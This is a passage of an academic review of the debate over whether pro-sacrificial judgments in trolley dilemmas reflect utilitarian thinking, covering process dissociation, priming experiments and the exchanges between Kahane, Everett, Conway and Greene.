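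### A local concern

Everett and Kahane report that in the 2018 studies U was unrelated, or even negatively related, to the utilitarian views that affluent people should do more for needy people in developing countries and that we must tackle climate change to prevent harm to future generations. In 2015, Kahane's group had asked about aid to the poor and sacrifices for future generations, and found that the answers were unrelated to conventional ratings of the sacrifices in the dilemmas.

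Conway and colleagues found no link even with process dissociation, which makes the 2015 result more convincing. After the findings on moral identity, a defender of the utilitarian label could have argued that the scoring had hidden a link in 2015 too. If people who support foreign aid were high in both U and D, the two tendencies would cancel out. Process dissociation can detect a link hidden in this way.

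Conway and Greene accepted this implication and described U as a commitment to the "local minimization of harm". They contrasted it with a "global pursuit of the greater good" that goes beyond what people conventionally expect of one another. In their taxonomy, ordinary people with a high U are at level 3, and there is no sign that they are at level 4.

A correlation of zero fits this reading well, because someone may want as few people as possible to die in the emergency in front of her and still hold ordinary views about charity. A negative correlation is harder to explain, because caring about harm close at hand should not make anyone care less about harm far away. It would make more sense if some people with a high U weigh numbers without much feeling for anyone, as level 2 describes.

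Kahane's own group has published evidence that is more favorable to Greene's side on this point. In their work on the Oxford scale, people who scored higher on impartial beneficence also found sacrifices somewhat less wrong. That study used conventional ratings, so the results don't distinguish whether a higher U or a lower D explains the connection.

The claim in the 2018 title holds if we read it narrowly. The "greater good" has to mean the good of the people in the dilemma, and "judgments" has to mean a tendency that contributes to people's answers, since U is estimated from many answers and any one approval may come from a high U, a low D or both. In his exchange with Kahane, Conway says that a single response to a single dilemma is often uninformative, or even misleading, about how the person arrived at it. Everett and Kahane, citing the 2018 paper, add that indifference to harm appears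 to be the stronger influence on approval. The evidence thus supports the view that concern for the people in danger is one source of pro-sacrificial judgments, but we cannot assume that a particular person who approves of the push is acting on that concern.

Read this way, the reply is close to what Kahane's group had already said. They thought that most people who approve of the sacrifice are following the ordinary idea that it is better to save more lives, and a wish to minimise harm locally is hard to tell apart from that idea. The 2018 studies strengthen the evidence for such a wish by linking it to moral traits, but they do not show that it extends to the impartial concern that Kahane's group looked for in their 2015 paper.

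Conway and colleagues also argued that sacrificial dilemmas are best used to study the processes behind judgments that agree with utilitarianism, rather than to identify individuals with utilitarian leanings. On this view, it matters less that people with a high U hold ordinary opinions about foreign aid. The same kind of deliberation could still lead one person to accept the push and another to conclude that she must give away most of her income. But correlations between people's traits and their answers, such as those in Studies 2–6, cannot establish that the two conclusions share a process. To test this, researchers would have to change how people deliberate and see whether both kinds of judgment change.

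## Kahane and Everett's answer and the exchanges since 2020

*Switching Tracks?* (2020) was Everett and Kahane's answer to the 2018 reply. By then they could already cite an experiment of this kind, but they began with the more basic question of whether, even within sacrificial dilemmas, the thinking that leads people to approve of the sacrifice resembles a utilitarian's. They then asked whether the same thinking leads people to utilitarian conclusions elsewhere.

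### Concern for outcomes within the dilemmas

Everett and Kahane ask whether people accept the sacrifice for reasons close to a utilitarian's. They grant that process dissociation helps here, because it separates indifference to harm from real concern about outcomes. But they deny that this concern is distinctively utilitarian, since on nearly all ethical theories it is better to save more lives. A utilitarian thinks we must save the most lives we can, even if that means killing one person to save two, or 50 to save 52. In 2020 they knew of no evidence from either scoring method that ordinary people think this, and they knew of some evidence that people do not.

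Part of this objection understates what a high U shows. A strict deontologist may think it better to save more lives and still refuse to kill to do so. She rejects harm in both versions of every dilemma, so her U is zero. A high U requires accepting harm when it brings about the better outcome, which goes beyond what nearly all ethical theories agree on. The point about duty is harder to answer. Process dissociation uses only whether people accept or reject the harm, so someone who thinks we may kill one person to save five gets the same U as someone who thinks we must.

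Edward Royzman and colleagues (2015) examined judgments of permissibility more closely, using the cognitive reflection test, a set of puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane, in *Moral Dilemmas*, a chapter of the *Cambridge Handbook of Moral Psychology*, report that people who did well on the test were more likely to judge both options in a dilemma permissible. "Utilitarian" is therefore a poor description of these people's view, but the finding is no reason to doubt their concern for the people in danger, because someone can badly want five strangers to live and still deny that anyone has a duty to kill to save them.

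There is also better evidence of that concern than the link between U and moral identity. Conway reports that people who are averse to seeing others suffer score high on both D and U. Distress at others' suffering is much closer to concern for them than wanting to be a moral person is.

Goldstein-Greenwood, Conway and colleagues (2020) asked people how they felt after making hypothetical choices. According to Demaree-Cotton and Kahane, many participants, especially those who had chosen the sacrifice, blamed themselves without believing that another choice would have been better. People who did not mind the victim's death would have little reason to blame themselves, so this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people usually approve of the sacrifice out of callousness.

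Everett and Kahane also repeated the 2015 objection that approval of sacrifice is not impartial, because it depends on whether the people killed or saved belong to one's own group. They knew of no research on whether people with a high U are more impartial within the dilemmas, and thought it unlikely. The evidence on approval cannot settle this, because a person might refuse to kill a compatriot to save five foreigners if he is especially averse to killing compatriots, if he cares less about saving foreigners, or both. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to estimate U and D for each combination of people killed and saved, and check whether U stays the same whoever is in danger, as an impartial person's would.

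### Judgments outside the dilemmas

Utilitarians disagree with common sense about many things besides killing one person to save five. They reject the ideas that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, that we owe more to our families than to strangers, and that harming someone is in itself worse than failing to help. Everett and Kahane regard impartial beneficence as the centre of utilitarianism. They point out that Peter Singer has defended infanticide in some circumstances, but that his main aims are to relieve the suffering of the world's poor and of animals.

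Conway and Greene had allowed that one kind of deliberation might lead different people to different utilitarian conclusions. Everett and Kahane reply that the little existing evidence counts against such a shared process.

Their main evidence is the priming experiment in *Priming intuition disfavors instrumental harm but not impartial beneficence* (Capraro, Everett and Earp, 2019), which used prompts to make people rely more on intuition or more on deliberation. Relying on intuition made people less willing to accept instrumental harm, as the dual-process model predicts, but had no comparable effect on their judgments about self-sacrifice and impartial concern for others. If deliberation generally moved people from common sense to utilitarian conclusions, relying on intuition should have reduced support for both.

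In a related experiment, reported in *Liking but devaluing animals*, Caviola and Capraro (2020) found that people prioritised humans over animals more when prompted to deliberate than when prompted to think emotionally. Everett and Kahane take this to mean that deliberation was associated with less impartiality. This is possible, but a utilitarian can favour humans if she believes that they have more welfare at stake, and people who deliberate may find this belief more plausible.

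The priming result is the most direct test of the claim about shared processes, but it is not conclusive. The effect on instrumental harm is itself uncertain. Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues (2020), in *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures*, reviewed experiments that made deliberation easier or harder, for example by imposing a time limit or a second task. They cite 12 papers that found the effect the dual-process model predicts and 10 that did not. An experiment that finds no effect on impartial beneficence could also have used a prompt too weak to change that kind of judgment. Everett and Kahane allow that deliberation may also support radical impartiality, because such impartiality is so counterintuitive.

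Everett and Kahane also recognize that impartial answers raise the same difficulty as pro-sacrificial ones. A man who would save a peace negotiator rather than his own mother may value everyone equally, or he may not care much about his mother. They suggest using process dissociation to separate the two explanations, as Conway had done for indifference to harm.

### What to call the judgment

Everett and Kahane accept that researchers may use any term they define clearly. They think the five-level taxonomy improves on psychologists' earlier loose use of "utilitarian judgment", because it makes clear that a level 1 judgment need not have any meaningful connection with utilitarianism. But they ask why anyone should name a judgment after a theory to which it is only accidentally related. The shared name may also suggest that these judgments share a psychological source, when all they have in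 common is that they agree with utilitarianism.

Everett and Kahane also argue that there is no reason to reserve the label "utilitarian" for judgments about sacrificial dilemmas. If agreeing with the theory is enough to earn the label, the view that we should make large sacrifices for distant strangers is just as utilitarian. The claim that empathic people make fewer utilitarian judgments would then be true for killing one to save five but false for giving to the poor. They therefore prefer the neutral term "pro-sacrificial".

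Conway's comparison with a house does not answer this objection, because nobody studies house-buying to find the psychological roots of a philosophy. But "pro-sacrificial" cannot replace every use of "utilitarian" in this research. It does not describe a high U well, because someone with a high U may approve of no more sacrifices than other people do.

### What the extra thinking does

Even if deliberation leads people to approve of a sacrifice, it is unclear what they are deliberating about. In the exchange with Conway, Kahane says that people who reject the push are presumably not bad at arithmetic, and that nobody needs much effort to see that five is more than one. He again proposes that the effort goes into overcoming a strong intuition, and adds that someone whose first impulse is to help at a train wreck might need the same effort to walk away selfishly.

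Everett and Kahane add that when the sacrifice saves 500 people instead of five, time pressure does not affect approval, even in emotional dilemmas. The arithmetic is equally easy in both cases. A defender of the dual-process model could say that a very large benefit is obvious enough to need no deliberation, so this finding does not show which account is right.

Patil and colleagues tested a related possibility, that good reasoners approve of more sacrifices only because they react less strongly to harm. Across eight studies with 4,204 participants, they measured reasoning through questionnaires, problem-solving tasks and brain anatomy, and used process dissociation in several. People who reasoned better, or were more inclined to reason, were more willing to choose the better outcome, but unlike callous people, whose D is low, they were no less averse to causing harm.

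This supports the dual-process model but does not refute Kahane. Two people could feel an equally strong aversion to harm in every dilemma. Both would reject every harm in the congruent versions, where there is no reason to cause it. In the incongruent versions, the first might overcome the aversion half of the time and the second only a fifth of the time.

| | Rejects harm, congruent | Rejects harm, incongruent | U | D |
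|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overcomes the aversion more often | 100% | 50% | .50 | 1 |
| Overcomes the aversion less often | 100% | 80% | .20 | 1 |

The two invented people differ only in how often they overcome an intuition when they see a reason to, and this difference shows up only in U. If reasoning ability helps people overcome intuitions this way, we should expect what Patil and colleagues found.

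Both explanations assume that people who approve of the sacrifice first feel drawn to reject it, but often they do not. Bago and De Neys (2019) asked participants for a quick first answer and then for a considered one. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane report that most of those who approved in the end had approved from the start. Other researchers tracked people's preferences while they were deciding and found that some moved from approval to rejection and others from rejection to approval.

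Demaree-Cotton and Kahane infer that reasoning lets people take more considerations into account, including some about duties, and so does not favour one type of moral conclusion. Moore and colleagues (2008) found that whether the victim would have died anyway affected the verdicts only of participants with high working memory capacity. Gamez-Djokic and Molden (2016) encouraged people to think about their duties and responsibilities, which made them reject more sacrifices, apparently through reasoning and without any change in emotion.

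Conway has moved partly towards this view. In a comment on the exchange with Kahane, he writes that researchers have "debunked" the "hard" dual-process model, which relies on reaction times and treats rejection as the fast, intuitive response. He defends a "soft" version in which an emotional aversion to harm and a deliberate assessment of outcomes operate largely in parallel, and the stronger one determines the judgment. He adds that a full account may need dozens of other processes. He still thinks the evidence from individual differences is solid, because the link between reasoning ability and approval replicates well across laboratories, though the effects of distraction and time pressure replicate less reliably.

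The soft model is easier to defend than Greene's original one, but it supports fewer conclusions. If people can reach either verdict by intuition or by reasoning, we cannot assume that approval is the more reasoned response. Patil and colleagues found an average tendency, and they note that none of their studies directly measured impartial beneficence. Their results therefore cannot show that the reasoning behind pro-sacrificial judgments also leads people to give more to strangers.

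### The exchange on the Brains Blog

Conway and Kahane debated these questions on the Brains Blog, a site about the philosophy and science of mind. The exchange is undated, but Kahane cites a preprint from March 2022, so it dates from that month or later. They disagree less there than the titles of their papers suggest, and Conway said he was pleased to see more agreement than he had expected.

Kahane and Conway both deny that sacrificial dilemmas reveal whether an ordinary person is a utilitarian or a deontologist. They agree that someone's willingness to push a stranger off a bridge tells us little or nothing about their willingness to give up their own income or life for others. If readers want to measure people's adherence to philosophical principles, Conway refers them to the work in which Kahane's group introduced the Oxford scale. Kahane accepts that sacrificial choices arise in medicine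 and war and that their psychology is worth studying.

They differ over how much attention such choices deserve. Kahane asks why psychologists should concentrate on them when people face so many other dilemmas, such as whether to send their children to private schools that most parents cannot afford. He mentions an analysis of 100,000 dilemmas from an internet forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and says few even remotely resemble a trolley case. He also doubts that trolley cases are a good model for medicine, since a doctor who killed one patient to save five would be committing murder.

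Conway replies that moral psychology is broader than Kahane implies, noting that only two of the 25 lectures in his own course are about dilemmas. He also argues that sacrificial choices are everywhere, because police officers, judges, parents, teachers and military commanders all impose harm on some people for a wider benefit.

Some of these examples fit badly. A judge who sentences a man because he deserves it is not sacrificing him for the benefit of others, and Conway concedes in his notes that he is assuming judges who think like utilitarians. In his example of the overwhelmed hospital, the administrator has to decide whom to treat, which is closer to letting a patient die than to pushing a man off a bridge. Process dissociation might still be useful for studying such decisions, but researchers would need to show that people who score high on U in the usual dilemmas also pay more attention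 to outcomes in these settings.

### Chapters for philosophers and psychologists

In 2023 the two sides published neighbouring chapters in a collection edited by the philosopher Hallvard Lillehammer. In *Trolley dilemmas from the philosopher’s armchair to the psychologist’s lab*, Kahane and Everett repeat both objections from their 2020 paper. They want psychologists to keep using trolley cases but stop treating them as central to the study of morality.

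Greene's chapter, *Trolleyology* (2023), defends the research and asks how people have misunderstood it. Lillehammer, in *The Trolley Problem*, writes that Greene addresses the challenges in Kahane and Everett's chapter and warns that translating psychological findings into categories such as "deontological" and "utilitarian", or the reverse, can cause misunderstandings. Kahane would agree with this warning, which also marks a change of emphasis since 2008, when Greene proposed that the two philosophical theories express two natural patterns of thought.

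Greene still thinks the research matters for ethics. According to Lillehammer, Greene argues that trolley studies expose patterns in our intuitions that do not survive critical scrutiny. This argument requires only that people who reject the push are responding to something that should not matter, so it doesn't depend on whether those who approve of the push are utilitarians.

Even if Greene is right about that, the argument supports only one part of utilitarianism. Someone could decide that her aversion to the push is unreliable and still see no duty to give most of her money away. Greene does not reduce the theory to sacrifice either. In *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, he and Lucius Caviola discuss the different ways people's thinking and behaviour depart from utilitarianism. Caviola had also worked with Kahane and Everett on the Oxford scale.

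Demaree-Cotton and Kahane go further and question whether the contrast between utilitarian and deontological thinking explains why dilemmas are hard. They define a genuine moral dilemma as a choice in which there are strong moral reasons against every option and it is appropriate to feel torn. Breaking a promise to meet a friend for coffee in order to help a dying child involves a trade-off between two moral values, but it is not a genuine dilemma. A hospital director who has one liver and two dying boys who need it does face a dilemma. The same value, saving a child's life, supports both options, so the director's difficulty cannot come from a conflict between an emotional rule against harm and a calculation of benefits.

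They suggest that some sacrificial dilemmas may have a similar structure. People may feel absolutely bound both to save lives and not to kill, so that whatever they do seems wrong. In one study by Robert Kurzban and colleagues (2012), some participants judged both options wrong when the researchers allowed that answer. A person like this might accept the sacrifice as the lesser of two wrongs. If she did so regularly, and refused harms that save nobody, she would have a high U. She would care about the people she saves, but she would be weighing one duty against another, not trying to maximise well-being.
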